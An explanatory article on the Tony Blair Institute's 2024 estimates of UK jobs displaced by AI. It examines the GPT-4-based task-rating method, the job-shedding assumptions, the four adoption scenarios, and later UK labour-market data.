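# The Tony Blair Institute's 2024 estimates of UK jobs displaced by AI

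## What the report is, and how it estimated the time AI could save

On 8 November 2024 the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), a London think tank and consultancy, published *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market*, a study of how artificial intelligence could change work in the United Kingdom. TBI estimated that AI could displace 1 to 3 million private-sector jobs over several decades, with losses peaking at between 60,000 and 275,000 a year. It called the yearly figures relatively modest, since British employers had been making about 450,000 people redundant in an average year. Its best guess was that the rise in unemployment caused by AI would peak in the low hundreds of thousands and then reverse. It also expected AI to add between 5 and 14 per cent to national income by 2050, most likely 11 per cent.

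Tony Blair, prime minister from 1997 to 2007, founded the institute in 2016, according to Consultancy.uk's *Tony Blair Institute comes under scrutiny for AI study* (2024). It works on political strategy, public policy and technology, and openly argues for governments to adopt AI. In May 2024, *Governing in the Age of AI* (Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper with the AI company Faculty, proposed a new model of the British state built around the technology. The researchers behind the November report also wanted ministers to speed up adoption, while improving retraining, job-matching and the financial safety net. They thought policies to hold AI back would probably fail and do damage. They estimated job losses to indicate how much disruption their preferred policy would have to deal with.

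### Exposure, displacement and unemployment

Exposure is the extent to which AI could affect the tasks in a job. A highly exposed job may disappear or just become easier to do, and the exposure figure does not show which. *Workers' exposure to AI*, a brief for the International Labour Organization by Merola, Ernst and colleagues, says exposure measures "cannot be interpreted as predictions of job displacement" because they leave out the productivity gains that can lower costs and expand demand, and that have accompanied net job growth in the past.

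Displacement is the number of workers made redundant because of AI, including those who later find new work. The unemployment effect is how many more people are out of work at a given date than would be without AI.

In a hypothetical insurance office with 100 clerks, AI could save 40 per cent of working hours, which equals the work of 40 people. The managers might keep everyone and process more claims, which would displace nobody. If they instead dismiss ten clerks, and seven of them have new jobs a year later, displacement is ten and the unemployment effect at that date is three. TBI's headline figures get smaller at each stage in the same way. The time AI could save is worth the annual output of 6 million workers, 1 to 3 million jobs would be displaced, and unemployment would rise by a few hundred thousand at the worst point. The 6 million figure measures saved time rather than job losses,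 because firms still have to decide how much of that time to turn into a smaller workforce.

The institute starts by estimating time saving, the share of working hours that AI could free by doing or speeding up tasks. This measures exposure in hours, and the researchers often call groups with a high time saving "exposed".

### From 20,000 tasks to a share of working time

The researchers assumed that technology takes over particular tasks within a job rather than the whole job. They therefore used O\*NET, a US government database that describes over 900 occupations through nearly 20,000 tasks. They had GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time, rate each task.

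The researchers began with about 200 tasks, roughly 1 per cent of the list. They compared GPT-4's answers on these tasks with their own expert assessments and with published evidence of what AI could do, and revised their prompts until the answers matched closely. The result was a rubric, a set of prompts that made GPT-4 consider factors such as the ethics of automating a task and the environment in which people do it. The researchers wrote that they had used the 200 tasks to "fine-tune" GPT-4, which in machine learning usually means changing the model itself through further training. However, in a statement that appeared in PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* (2024), the institute described the process as "prompting it with a rubric of rules". By that account, the researchers changed their prompts but not the model.

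GPT-4 then worked through the whole list in stages, which TBI had set out in a July 2024 paper that used the same method for the public sector. GPT-4 first sorted each task by several features that affect whether AI can do it. The researchers put the result into a second prompt as an initial view of whether AI was likely to manage the task. In the final stage, GPT-4 named the type of tool, estimated the time saved and judged whether the tool would be worth its cost. Card quotes the July paper on this stage in *Credible Estimates and Open Science*.

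The remaining steps are arithmetic. For each occupation the researchers averaged the task ratings, weighting each by the share of working time that the task takes up:

time saving of an occupation = sum over its tasks of (share of working time × share of that time saved)

For example, if surveyors spent half their week on paperwork that AI could cut by 60 per cent and the other half on site visits that it could not shorten, AI would save them 30 per cent of their time. The researchers then combined the occupation figures with the UK Labour Force Survey, the official household survey of who works in which job, to calculate totals for the British workforce.

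The institute also sorted the time savings by the kind of tool that would produce them, because a firm can start using a free chatbot much sooner than a warehouse robot.

| Type of tool | Examples in the report |
|---|---|
| Free AI tools | ChatGPT, Google's Gemini |
| Low-cost software | Microsoft Copilot, payroll systems, scheduling assistants |
| Bespoke or internally trained systems | McKinsey's chatbot Lilli, which draws on the firm's internal documents; Walmart's route-planning software |
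| Low-cost sensory devices | Cameras, microphones, thermometers and radio tags combined with fairly basic AI |
| High-cost equipment and robotics | Medical scanners, drones, Amazon's warehouse robots |

The researchers left two kinds of savings out of the total. They dropped the savings from high-cost equipment in the many occupations where it would save less than 10 per cent of working time, because no employer would buy a robot to save a few minutes a day. They also dropped the few tasks for which GPT-4 had estimated a saving but could not name a technology, because the technology might not exist yet.

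### What the ratings added up to

The Tony Blair Institute concluded that full adoption of AI could save 23.8 per cent of working time in the private sector and 22.9 per cent across the whole economy. The public-sector figure was lower, partly because the public sector has more roles, such as judges and many carers, in which the researchers thought replacing people would be unethical. The figure of 6 million workers' output comes from applying the 23.8 per cent to the private sector's nearly 25 million workers.

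The estimated time savings were largest in office work. Administrative occupations had the highest saving, at 46 per cent, followed by sales occupations at 33.4 per cent. Professional occupations had a saving of more than a quarter. By industry, the saving was nearly 30 per cent in banking and finance, nearly a quarter in manufacturing and 16 per cent in construction. Among single occupations, it ranged from almost nothing for motorcycle mechanics, who do complicated physical work in changing conditions, to nearly 60 per cent for telemarketers. Most of the saving came from software. Even in manufacturing, equipment and robotics contributed less than 3 percentage points.

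Estimated time savings differed between groups mostly because the groups hold different jobs. Highly educated workers had much larger savings than those with few or no qualifications, the reverse of the pattern in earlier waves of automation. Women in the private sector had savings about 3 per cent higher than men's, largely because men hold most of the manual jobs. Savings varied little by age or region. They peaked at 25.2 per cent among people aged 30 to 34, and Wales had the lowest savings of any region.

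All of these figures are upper limits, because the researchers assumed that every firm would adopt the tools and use them well. They assumed that AI would have roughly the abilities it had in 2024, and left out artificial general intelligence. They counted only the hours saved and ignored any change in the quality of the work.

The researchers found that AI could assist with about half of all private-sector tasks and could fully replace very few. If those tasks take up about half of working time, a total saving of 23.8 per cent means that AI cuts the time spent on them by nearly half. That is a large average effect to expect across so many kinds of work, and it came from GPT-4's ratings.

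### The dispute over GPT-4 as the rater

The argument about those ratings began four months before the November report. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024), which Blair launched on 9 July, found that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. Dunton (2024), in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*, reported that the institute's plan would cut 1.15 million jobs over two parliaments. Within days, the news site 404 Media and others pointed out that the numbers came from GPT-4. The researchers had used it because, they wrote, relying on expert judgement for each task would make the analysis "intractable".

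Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, rejected the method. Bender told 404 Media, in remarks that PC Gamer repeated, that a language model produces synthetic text and "no amount of remixing will turn it into a sound empirical basis". Bender is surely right that asking the model twice in different ways did not help, because the second answer comes from the same model and will tend to share the first answer's mistakes. But the wider claim goes too far, because researchers can test whether GPT-4's ratings track real time savings by comparing them with human ratings or, better, with measured times. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), the best-known earlier study of this type, had used both human raters and GPT-4 to rate O\*NET tasks.

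Dallas Card, who researches language technology, made that comparison and asked why TBI had left the human raters out. Card also complained that the institute had not published enough detail for anyone to repeat the work. Critics of the report seemed to assume that a panel of experts would have settled the matter, which Card doubted. For example, one O\*NET task is to compile and analyse data on things like drainage and the location of structures, for environmental reports and landscaping plans. Some sort of AI is almost certainly in use for this already, and better tools would change what the task consists of. There is then no clear answer to what percentage of the task's time AI "saves", whoever does the rating, so if Card is right, better raters would solve only part of the problem.

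Parmy Olson, in a Bloomberg Opinion column that the Taipei Times (2024) also ran, added that the task descriptions are vague enough to trouble a human expert, and that GPT-4 had to take several steps to reach each estimate and could make an error at any of them. Olson also attacked Blair's claim that AI could do 40 per cent of public-sector work. The paper's 40 per cent referred to tasks that AI could only partly automate, and it estimated the time saved at 20 per cent, so the fault lay as much in how the finding was retold as in the method.

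Olson also raised the institute's funding. Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, had pledged it US$375 million, according to The Times. A spokesman replied that Blair was not recommending Oracle to the government and that Ellison's was not the only large donation. The pledge strengthens Card's case for publishing the ratings, though it doesn't make any estimate wrong.

### What the institute's checks can show

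TBI answered that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results". It pointed to the 200 test tasks and to its comparisons with published experiments, including a 2023 study by Noy and Zhang. This partly answers Card's complaint, because the researchers used human judgement to tune the prompts. But they adjusted the prompts until GPT-4's ratings matched their own on those 200 tasks, so the match is no evidence that its ratings of the other 19,000 or so were accurate. Testing that would have required a second set of human-rated tasks that weren't used in the tuning, and TBI doesn't mention one in its description of the method.

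*The Impact of AI on the Labour Market: Technical Annex* (2024), which accompanies the November report, describes this use of ChatGPT as "a form of the wisdom of the crowds", reasoning that the model has absorbed a great deal of what people know. A crowd's average is accurate when its members err independently, because their errors cancel. Averaging over thousands of tasks will remove GPT-4's random errors, but not a consistent tendency to rate too high or too low. If the ratings are all a fifth too high, the true time saving is just under 20 per cent, and the estimate of 6 million workers falls to 5 million.

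In the annex, the institute also compares its estimates with the results of an experiment. GPT-4's ratings implied a time saving of 24.7 per cent for management analysts and 19.5 per cent for project-management specialists, which the institute judged very close to what the experiment had found for similar tasks. The institute had already given both figures in a 44-page version of the July paper. The experiment is very probably the one in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which the November report cites elsewhere. The researchers gave 758 consultants realistic assignments, and those with GPT-4 worked 25.1 per cent faster on 18 tasks chosen to suit AI.

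The match supports the ratings less than it appears to, because it covers only two of more than 900 occupations, both desk jobs of the type that researchers had studied most. It doesn't test the 46 per cent figure for administrative work. The comparison also sets different measures side by side. The consultants saved a quarter of their time on tasks picked because AI is good at them, whereas TBI's 24.7 per cent covers everything a management analyst does, including work that AI barely helps with. If AI suited half of an analyst's week, saving a quarter of the time on that half would save about 12 per cent overall. To reach 24.7 per cent, AI would have to save about half the time on the suitable tasks, twice what the experiment found. Bespoke systems, which TBI did count, might save that much. Still, the comparison gives at least as much reason to suspect that the ratings are too high as to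 trust them.

According to the Harvard Digital Data Design Institute, the same experiment found that consultants with GPT-4 did worse than those without it on tasks outside the AI's range, and had no obvious way to tell which tasks those were. Time saved in reaching a wrong answer is worth little, but TBI's measure cannot subtract it.

Checks of this sort don't test whether American data suit British jobs. Olson thought O\*NET was a poor fit for an organisation as unusual as the National Health Service. The objection is weaker for private firms, since a payroll clerk in Leeds probably does much the same work as one in Ohio, but the method assumes that the two divide their time alike. It also assumes that everyone in an occupation does the same mix of tasks. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) tries to correct both faults. It still uses language models to rate the tasks, but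 it takes the tasks, and how much each one matters in a job, from what British workers reported in the Skills and Employment Surveys. It is not known whether the American weights make TBI's 23.8 per cent too high or too low.

Replacing the ratings with measurements would be a bigger improvement. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, has started on this by piloting a study in which people carry out tasks based on O\*NET under controlled conditions. The study aims for a representative sample of the British workforce.

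## From hours saved to jobs displaced and people unemployed

An employer whose staff save a quarter of their time can cut jobs or produce more. To get from hours to redundancies, the Tony Blair Institute therefore had to assume a shedding share, the part of the saved time that firms turn into a smaller workforce. In its most likely scenario the share is one quarter. The calculation is then short:

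25 million private-sector workers × 23.8 per cent of working time × one quarter = about 1.5 million jobs

The 3 million at the top of the headline range comes from a scenario with the same time saving, so firms there must turn about half of the saved time into job cuts. The report's main text describes this share only as "much higher", without giving a figure. The yearly figures also support one half, since redundancies in that scenario peak at 274,000 a year, exactly twice the peak in a scenario with the same speed of adoption and 1.5 million jobs lost. The 1.5 million estimate uses the historic rate of job cuts and the 3 million estimate uses double that rate, although the report's summary bases the whole range on "historic rates of labour shedding".

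The lowest scenario has 800,000 redundancies, not the 1 million at the bottom of TBI's range. In that scenario, small firms never get affordable versions of the more expensive AI systems, which lowers the time saving to 15.8 per cent. A quarter of that saving would be just under 1 million jobs, and the figure is probably lower still because adoption is only just past halfway by 2050. TBI may have rounded up. But the low end of its yearly range, 60,000 redundancies, comes from this same scenario, so the matching range for total losses is 0.8 to 3 million.

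The range covers only private firms. It excludes the 1.15 million public-sector posts that TBI's July plan would reportedly cut, although people who lost those posts would be looking for work in the same labour market.

### Where the one quarter comes from

TBI justified the share as consistent with other studies of AI and with how firms had cut staff in past recessions.

One of the studies, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the bank Goldman Sachs, estimated that AI could automate a quarter of American work and displace 7 per cent of workers. Seven is 28 per cent of 25, which is close to TBI's share. However, to get the 7 per cent, the economists assumed, "for illustration", that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the work and only assist those in jobs where it could do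 less. With a lower cut-off, they would have counted more workers as displaced.

The other study, *Transformed by AI* (2024) by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), another London think tank, did use a lower cut-off. IPPR assumed that where AI could speed up more than 40 per cent of a job's tasks, firms would produce the same output with fewer people. In all other jobs, everyone would stay and produce more. IPPR also calculated how many jobs would go if firms turned all of the saved time into cuts. Comparing the two results gives a shedding share of 36 per cent for the AI of the time and 56 per cent for AI that firms have built into their own systems, both well above a quarter. IPPR said that its scenarios were tools for thinking and not predictions, and neither study includes data on what firms do once AI has saved them time.

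The evidence from recessions does come from observed behaviour. Arpaia and Curci (2010), in *EU labour market behaviour during the Great Recession*, compared falls in employment with falls in output. In Germany, France, Italy and the UK, employment fell by 0.25 per cent for each 1 per cent of output lost in the recession of 2008 and 2009. If firms responded to AI in the same way, a firm that needed 1 per cent less work would cut its staff by 0.25 per cent. But the paper also gives an average of 0.34 per cent for earlier recessions in those four countries. For the United States, it gives 0.24 per cent in the average recession and 1.05 per cent in 2008 and 2009, when employment fell slightly faster than output.

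The table below applies these shares to the 6 million workers' worth of saved time. The job totals are calculations from the published figures.

| Basis for the shedding share | Share | Jobs displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Four large EU economies, 2008–09 (Arpaia and Curci) | 25% | 1.5 million |
| Goldman Sachs (Hatzius and colleagues) | 28% | 1.7 million |
| Same four economies, average recession (Arpaia and Curci) | 34% | 2.0 million |
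| IPPR, AI as of 2024 (*Transformed by AI*) | 36% | 2.2 million |
| IPPR, AI built into firms' systems (*Transformed by AI*) | 56% | 3.3 million |

One quarter is therefore close to the lowest share that TBI's own sources support. It may also be too low because of how employers responded to the downturn in 2008 and 2009. Arpaia and Curci found that European employers limited job losses by shortening hours and hoarding labour, which means keeping more staff than they currently needed. Hoarding makes sense for a firm that expects its orders to return. When AI takes over half of a clerk's work, that work won't return, so the firm has less reason to keep the clerk unless it finds them other work.

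But a firm in a recession is short of money and customers, while a firm that has just become more productive can cut its prices and sell more. Recession data cannot show which of these differences matters more. A share of about a third seems at least as reasonable as a quarter, and it would put the central estimate at 2 million jobs.

### The four scenarios

In its technical annex, the Tony Blair Institute made each year's redundancies proportional to the share of the rollout that happens that year, so redundancies peak when adoption is fastest. If firms complete 5 per cent of the rollout in 2036, then 5 per cent of the 1.5 million, or 75,000 people, lose their jobs that year.

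The institute then varied the speed of adoption, the shedding share and the re-employment lag, which is the number of years between firms adopting AI and new kinds of work appearing for displaced workers.

| Scenario | Jobs displaced | Peak redundancies a year | Re-employment lag | Peak unemployment effect | Gain in GDP by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailwind (most likely) | 1.5 million | About 100,000, around 2040 | 5 years | 340,000 in 2040 | 11% |
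| Jet stream (most optimistic) | 1.5 million | 137,000, mid-2030s | 3 years | 290,000 in 2035 | 14% |
| Whirlwind (most disruptive to jobs) | 3 million | 274,000, mid-2030s | 10 years | 1.5 million around 2040 | 14% |
| Breeze (slow and disappointing) | 800,000 | 60,000, mid-2040s | 10 years | 400,000 in the late 2040s | 5% |

The "low hundreds of thousands" in the report's summary is the best guess, taken from the tailwind scenario. Estimates across the four scenarios range from 290,000 to 1.5 million. About 1.4 million people were unemployed in the UK when TBI published the report, so the 1.5 million in the whirlwind scenario would roughly double unemployment, to a level last seen in the recession of the early 1990s. The institute expected little effect on unemployment in the near term, putting it at 30,000 in 2030 in the tailwind scenario and no more than 180,000 in any scenario.

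Most of the GDP gain comes from the time saved. In the tailwind scenario, AI tools cost on average about 70 per cent less than the labour they replace, which raises productivity by 8 per cent. Higher productivity leads firms to invest more, which adds another 3 per cent. The total gain is worth more than £300 billion a year in today's terms. The jet stream and whirlwind scenarios both end with GDP 14 per cent higher, but unemployment peaks five times higher in the whirlwind.

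### The comparison with ordinary redundancies

TBI compared the job losses from AI with the previous decade's average of 450,000 redundancies a year. The AI losses would come on top of these. In the peak year, total redundancies would rise by roughly a fifth to about 550,000 in the tailwind scenario, and by 60 per cent to about 725,000 in the whirlwind scenario.

Comparing AI displacement with ordinary redundancies gives a fair sense of scale. The labour market absorbs 450,000 redundancies a year, and another 100,000 would not overwhelm it. The comparison is less useful for judging how easily people would find new jobs. A payroll clerk who loses a job in an ordinary year can apply to other firms that need payroll clerks, but if AI is the cause, those firms are probably cutting the same posts. TBI expected the disruption to reach administrative and sales staff first, and women earlier than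 men.

Redundancy figures also miss people whom firms never hire. *Transformed by AI* suggests that companies tend to respond to AI by recruiting less rather than dismissing staff, and gives early examples such as IBM's decision to pause hiring for back-office jobs that AI might take over. A firm that shrinks this way makes nobody redundant, but it has fewer openings for school leavers and people already out of work. If many firms do the same, redundancies could stay low while unemployment rises.

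### Two routes back to work

In TBI's model, displaced workers find work again partly because higher productivity increases the demand for labour. When workers produce more per hour, prices tend to fall and wages tend to rise, so people buy more and firms need more staff. TBI assumed that each 1 per cent rise in productivity increases the demand for labour by 0.57 per cent one year later.

At that ratio, the tailwind's 8 per cent rise in productivity would increase demand for labour by about 4.6 per cent. Across 25 million private-sector jobs, that is more than 1.1 million jobs, equal to three-quarters of the number of people displaced, though the institute may have applied the ratio more narrowly.

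The source for the 0.57 figure is weak. TBI took it from Morén and Wändal (2019), *The employment elasticity of economic growth*, a student essay from the University of Gothenburg that covers 168 countries. Morén and Wändal measured how much employment changed with each 1 per cent rise in GDP, which is not the same as the effect of productivity, because GDP also grows when more people are in work. If GDP rises by 1 per cent and employment by 0.57 per cent, output per worker has risen by only about 0.43 per cent, and the ratio does not show that the extra output per worker caused any of the hiring. The results ranged from −0.32 in one country to 2.61 in another, and were lower in developed countries than in developing ones. If the true effect is smaller than 0.57, more of the displaced workers have to wait for the other route.

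That route is the creation of new kinds of work. Information technology, for example, led to jobs for web designers and digital marketers. Hatzius and colleagues cite research by the economist David Autor and others, who found that 60 per cent of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. This is good evidence that new work appears in the long run, but it does not show how long that takes, and the people who lose the old jobs may not be the ones who get the new ones. Carsten Jung of IPPR told PoliticsHome that market signals often reach workers too late for them to choose the right training, and that without government help the transition "could be quite brutal for some people".

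### Why the slow scenario has more unemployment than the fast one

AI displaces far fewer people in the breeze than in the jet stream, and does so more slowly, yet unemployment peaks higher. The reason is the lag. As with any queue, the number of people waiting depends on how many join each year and how long each one waits. Multiplying the peak redundancies by the lag gives a rough figure:

Jet stream: 137,000 a year × 3 years = about 410,000

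Breeze: 60,000 a year × 10 years = 600,000

The institute's own peaks are lower, at 290,000 and 400,000, because redundancies do not stay at their highest rate for the whole period and rising demand brings some people back into work after a year. The rough method still ranks all four scenarios in the right order, giving 500,000 for the tailwind and 2.7 million for the whirlwind.

The breeze scenario does worse only because TBI combined slow adoption with a ten-year lag, so the result doesn't show that slow adoption causes unemployment. With the jet stream's three-year lag, the same multiplication gives 180,000, the lowest of all. The combination has some logic, since an economy that is slow to adopt AI may also be slow to invent uses for it. But it is still an assumption, and it favours the institute's view that governments should speed up adoption.

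### How much depends on the lag

Only the ten-year lag is based on evidence. In the annex, the Tony Blair Institute compared American productivity figures with estimates by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of how fast new tasks had appeared. It found that new tasks tended to raise demand for labour about a decade after productivity rose. For the tailwind, the institute shortened the lag to five years, arguing that each major technology has spread faster than the one before.

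Faster spread is a stronger reason to expect earlier job losses than earlier new jobs, because new jobs depend on people inventing products, building firms and training workers. Cheap AI might speed up those steps too, but TBI's historical comparison does not show that it will. If the tailwind had the historical lag of ten years and nothing else changed, the rough multiplication would give 1 million. Scaling that down in the same proportion as the published scenarios gives a peak between 550,000 and 700,000, above the low hundreds of thousands.

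TBI also assumes that new work eventually catches up with displacement. Hatzius and colleagues used the same estimates by Acemoglu and Restrepo to point out that technology created work about as fast as it displaced workers only until around 1980, and that displacement has been faster since. TBI acknowledged this and attributed it to "so-so automation", meaning technology that replaces workers without making production much more efficient. It thought AI's productivity gains would be too large for the pattern to continue. That is reasonable for the tailwind and jet stream scenarios, but less so for the breeze, where the gains are small. The decades after 1980 did not bring permanent mass unemployment, so if new work falls short again, some of the harm may be lower pay or people giving up the search for work, which the unemployment effect would not capture.

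A more basic difficulty is that the institute held AI's abilities at their 2024 level, so AI in its scenarios cannot take over the new tasks that appear in the 2030s and 2040s. Past technologies could do only a limited range of things, which left new work to people. If AI can do the new tasks too, a new product need not bring new jobs, and the length of the lag hardly matters.

Data from the first years of AI adoption cannot settle any of this. A lag of five or ten years cannot show up in the data until at least that much time has passed, and the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) found that the evidence did not yet clearly answer many of the questions that matter most for policy.

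### How unlikely the whirlwind is

TBI did not consider the whirlwind scenario "particularly likely", since AI would have to replace existing workers very effectively and yet lead to no new goods or services. That reason does not match the scenario, in which new work arrives after ten years. TBI found the same delay in the historical data, and the report suggests ordinary causes for it, such as the time between developing a product and selling it in large numbers. The shedding share of one half lies between the two shares implied by IPPR's figures.

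A better reason for doubt is that the whirlwind scenario requires the high share, the long lag and very fast adoption all at once, and any of these might not happen. But TBI says firms in this scenario dismiss more people because they have no new work to give them, so a long lag makes a high share more likely.

The scenarios also leave out a less extreme case, in which AI spreads as fast as in the jet stream and firms shed the same quarter of the saved time, but new work takes the usual ten years to appear. Half as many people would lose their jobs as in the whirlwind, and unemployment would peak at very roughly 750,000 above where it would otherwise be. That is more than twice the best guess, and TBI has no scenario between 400,000 and 1.5 million.

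## How fast firms were assumed to adopt AI, and what has happened since

The Tony Blair Institute expected redundancies to peak in the mid-2030s or later because it expected AI adoption to follow an S-shaped curve. A few firms adopt a new technology early, most of the rest follow within a fairly short period, and the last ones adopt it slowly. Since redundancies follow the rollout, they would be highest when adoption is fastest.

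The curve tracks effective adoption, which means firms using AI well enough to gain the time savings. A firm whose staff occasionally ask ChatGPT to tidy up an email does not count. TBI gave these dates:

| Scenario | Large firms | Small firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailwind | 10% by 2030, 90% by the early 2040s | 10% by the mid-2030s, nearly 90% by 2050 | 10% by the early 2030s, 90% by 2050 |
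| Jet stream and whirlwind | 10% by 2030, 90% before 2040 | 90% by the mid-2040s | Close to 100% by 2050 |
| Breeze | – | At most 60%, after 2050 | Just over 50% by 2050 |

A logistic curve, the usual mathematical form of an S-curve, shows how much the speed matters:

redundancies in the peak year ≈ 1.1 × total jobs displaced ÷ years taken to go from 10 to 90 per cent adoption

In the tailwind scenario, firms take about 18 years to adopt AI, which gives 92,000 redundancies in the peak year, close to TBI's own figure of almost 100,000. If firms reached the same level of adoption in six years, the peak would be 275,000 a year, the top of TBI's range, although total job losses would still be 1.5 million. TBI's reassuring comparison with 450,000 ordinary redundancies a year therefore depends on adoption taking decades.

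### Why TBI expected adoption to take decades

TBI used the internet as its benchmark and assumed that firms would adopt AI a little faster. Firms already have the computers and connections that AI software needs, whereas they had to install much of that equipment to go online, and new technologies have tended to spread faster over time. TBI also cited an estimate that more than half of Americans had used ChatGPT within ten months of its launch, a level that the internet took 17 years to reach. That comparison is weak evidence about firms, because anyone can try a free chatbot without changing how their employer works. In its annex, TBI acknowledged that firms first have to experiment to find the best way to reorganise production around a new technology.

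Cost explains most of the gap in adoption between large and small firms. TBI expected firms with more than 500 employees to move first, because they can afford to experiment. They would start with free tools, then buy subscription software and cheap devices, and finally adopt bespoke systems and robots. Most small firms could not pay for a bespoke system, so they would have to wait for platformisation, in which specialist companies turn such systems into products that a whole industry can buy. In the tailwind scenario, it would take until the late 2050s for 90 per cent of small firms to have these tools.

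This wait matters a great deal to the estimate because the Tony Blair Institute attributes 7.2 of the 23.8 percentage points of working time that AI could save to bespoke systems in small firms. If small firms could instead buy a general AI product that works from their own files without special training, much of that saving would come years earlier, and the redundancies would happen over a shorter period.

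### What TBI left out

TBI excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that can adapt to different contexts much as people do and is not limited to specific tasks. Its reasons were that the disruption could be enormous and that experts still thought the technology was "some decades away". It cited a group of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, who put the chance of AGI at 12 per cent by 2043, 40 per cent by 2070 and 60 per cent by 2100. In a survey of more than 350 AI professionals, half thought there was at least an even chance of AGI by 2060.

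Even on those forecasts, AGI was a large omission from TBI's scenarios. TBI's estimates run to 2050 and beyond, and a chance of AGI that rises from 12 per cent by 2043 to 40 per cent by 2070 would be roughly 20 per cent by 2050. The forecasts also predate the progress of 2025 and 2026.

The estimates could also go out of date without AGI, if AI can do more of the 20,000 tasks than GPT-4's ratings allowed for in 2024. AI agents are systems that carry out work in many steps by themselves. The UK government's January 2026 assessment found that the length of the coding, cybersecurity and research tasks they could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would have grown about twelvefold between TBI's publication and December 2026. The assessment also cited a test on more than 1,300 tasks drawn from professionals' real work, which took experts seven hours on average. The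 best model's output was as good as the experts' or better in nearly half of cases. The tasks were precisely specified and self-contained, unlike much office work, but they were far larger than the single tasks GPT-4 had rated for TBI.

More capable AI would change most of the model. With a shedding share of one quarter, each extra percentage point of time saving displaces about 60,000 more people, so doubling the time saving would displace about 3 million, as many as in the whirlwind scenario. The shedding share would probably rise as well. When AI can do half of a clerk's work, the firm still needs someone to do the other half, but it wouldn't if AI could do all of it. Adoption would also no longer follow a single curve, because firms would start adopting each new set of abilities before they had finished adopting the last. Redundancies might then stay high for a long time, rather than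 peak and fall as TBI projects.

In an economic model from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI systems, the share of tasks that AI can do grows over time. In the model, AI lowers wages and the demand for labour in office and professional work, and some of the workers affected have to move into other occupations, including construction and electrical work. Anthropic's scenarios include this change of occupation, which TBI's calculation leaves out, but Anthropic attaches no probabilities to them, so they are not a rival forecast.

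### How many firms use AI

The tailwind scenario assumes that 10 per cent of large firms adopt AI effectively by 2030. Official figures for business AI use are already higher, but the scenario counts only effective adoption. In the survey data from July 2025 that the UK government used, 36 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees had adopted AI, as had 23 per cent of those with 50 to 249 and 14 per cent of those with five to nine. About one firm in five used AI or planned to, and adoption had more than doubled since late 2023.

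The two sets of figures measure different things. The government counted any use of AI as adoption, and fewer than a third of employees at those firms used it. In a separate government survey, 56 per cent of firms using AI reported higher productivity, mostly by up to 20 per cent, but these were the firms' own guesses.

*AI at Work*, an article from the market-research company IBISWorld, gives a rough idea of the gap, reporting that 35 per cent of small and medium-sized British firms used AI in 2024 but only 11 per cent used it to a significant degree to automate or streamline their work. The 35 per cent figure is much higher than the official ones, which suggests that surveys differ a lot in what they count as use. If the same proportion held among large firms, about 11 per cent of them would have been making significant use of AI by mid-2025, five years before TBI expected 10 per cent to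 be using it effectively. A firm can make "significant" use of AI without gaining all the time savings that TBI estimated, so this doesn't show that the tailwind is too slow. But it does suggest that adoption is unlikely to start later than TBI assumed, at least among large firms.

### Unemployment since the report

Total unemployment soon rose by much more than the 180,000 that TBI gave as the most AI would add by 2030. It was about 1.4 million when TBI published its report and reached 1.79 million by the third quarter of 2025, according to the recruitment company Pertemps (2025). The rate for August to October 2025 was 5.1 per cent, the highest for almost five years according to FE News' *ONS Labour Market* (2025).

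The unemployment rate then fell to 4.9 per cent in May to July 2026, according to the UK's statistics office, the ONS (2026), and to 4.6 per cent in July to September, according to EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026). TBI's figures of 1.4 million unemployed people in a labour force of 33 million imply a rate of about 4.2 per cent in 2024.

None of this confirms or refutes the projections. In the tailwind scenario, TBI expected AI to add 30,000 people to unemployment by 2030. That is about 0.1 per cent of the labour force, and the published unemployment rate moved by three times as much between the spring and summer of 2026. There were 390,000 more unemployed people in 2025. If AI caused one in thirteen of those cases, unemployment due to AI reached TBI's 2030 figure five years early, but the total doesn't show how many AI caused.

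The ONS also warns that the survey behind the unemployment rate produced volatile estimates for mid-2023 and the whole of 2024, the period from which TBI took its starting point. Improvements to the survey since then have probably made recent employment growth look stronger than it was. Tax records, which the ONS considers the most reliable measure of the number of employees, show 101,000 fewer people on payrolls in July 2026 than a year earlier.

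Redundancy figures would be a more direct check, but TBI's timeline implies very few AI redundancies this early. On a logistic curve with TBI's dates, firms would have completed only 2 or 3 per cent of the rollout by 2026, and AI would be causing very roughly 10,000 redundancies a year, about a fiftieth of the usual number. Employers in Great Britain gave notice of more potential redundancies in October 2026 than a month or a year earlier, according to Financial News' *Potential redundancies rise on month and year in October, ONS indicators show* (2026), but these notices cover redundancies planned for any reason.

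ONS estimates of redundancies by industry do little to show why people lost their jobs. They do not separate a programmer whose work AI has taken over from one whose employer lost a contract. When an MP asked in November 2026 whether the Department for Work and Pensions collects data on how long redundant technology workers take to find new jobs and what they then earn, the minister pointed to these estimates (UK Parliament, *Unemployment*, 2026).

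### Whether AI is behind the fall in hiring

Hiring has weakened more clearly than employment. Vacancies fell to 690,000 in August to October 2026, the lowest level since 2014 outside the pandemic, according to EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back* (2026). The drop was mainly in smaller businesses, and ONS's *Labour market overview, UK* (2026) reports that these firms blame higher labour costs. If AI were the main cause, the fall should have been sharpest among large firms, which use AI most.

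The industries losing jobs also suggest causes other than AI. Hospitality, where AI can do relatively little, accounted for 53 per cent of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025, according to the UK government. Vigar (2026), in *Labour Market Briefing*, quotes the chief economist of the Learning and Work Institute as saying that hospitality and retail had lost 140,000 jobs in the past year. Retail is a less clear case, since TBI found the second-largest time savings in sales occupations.

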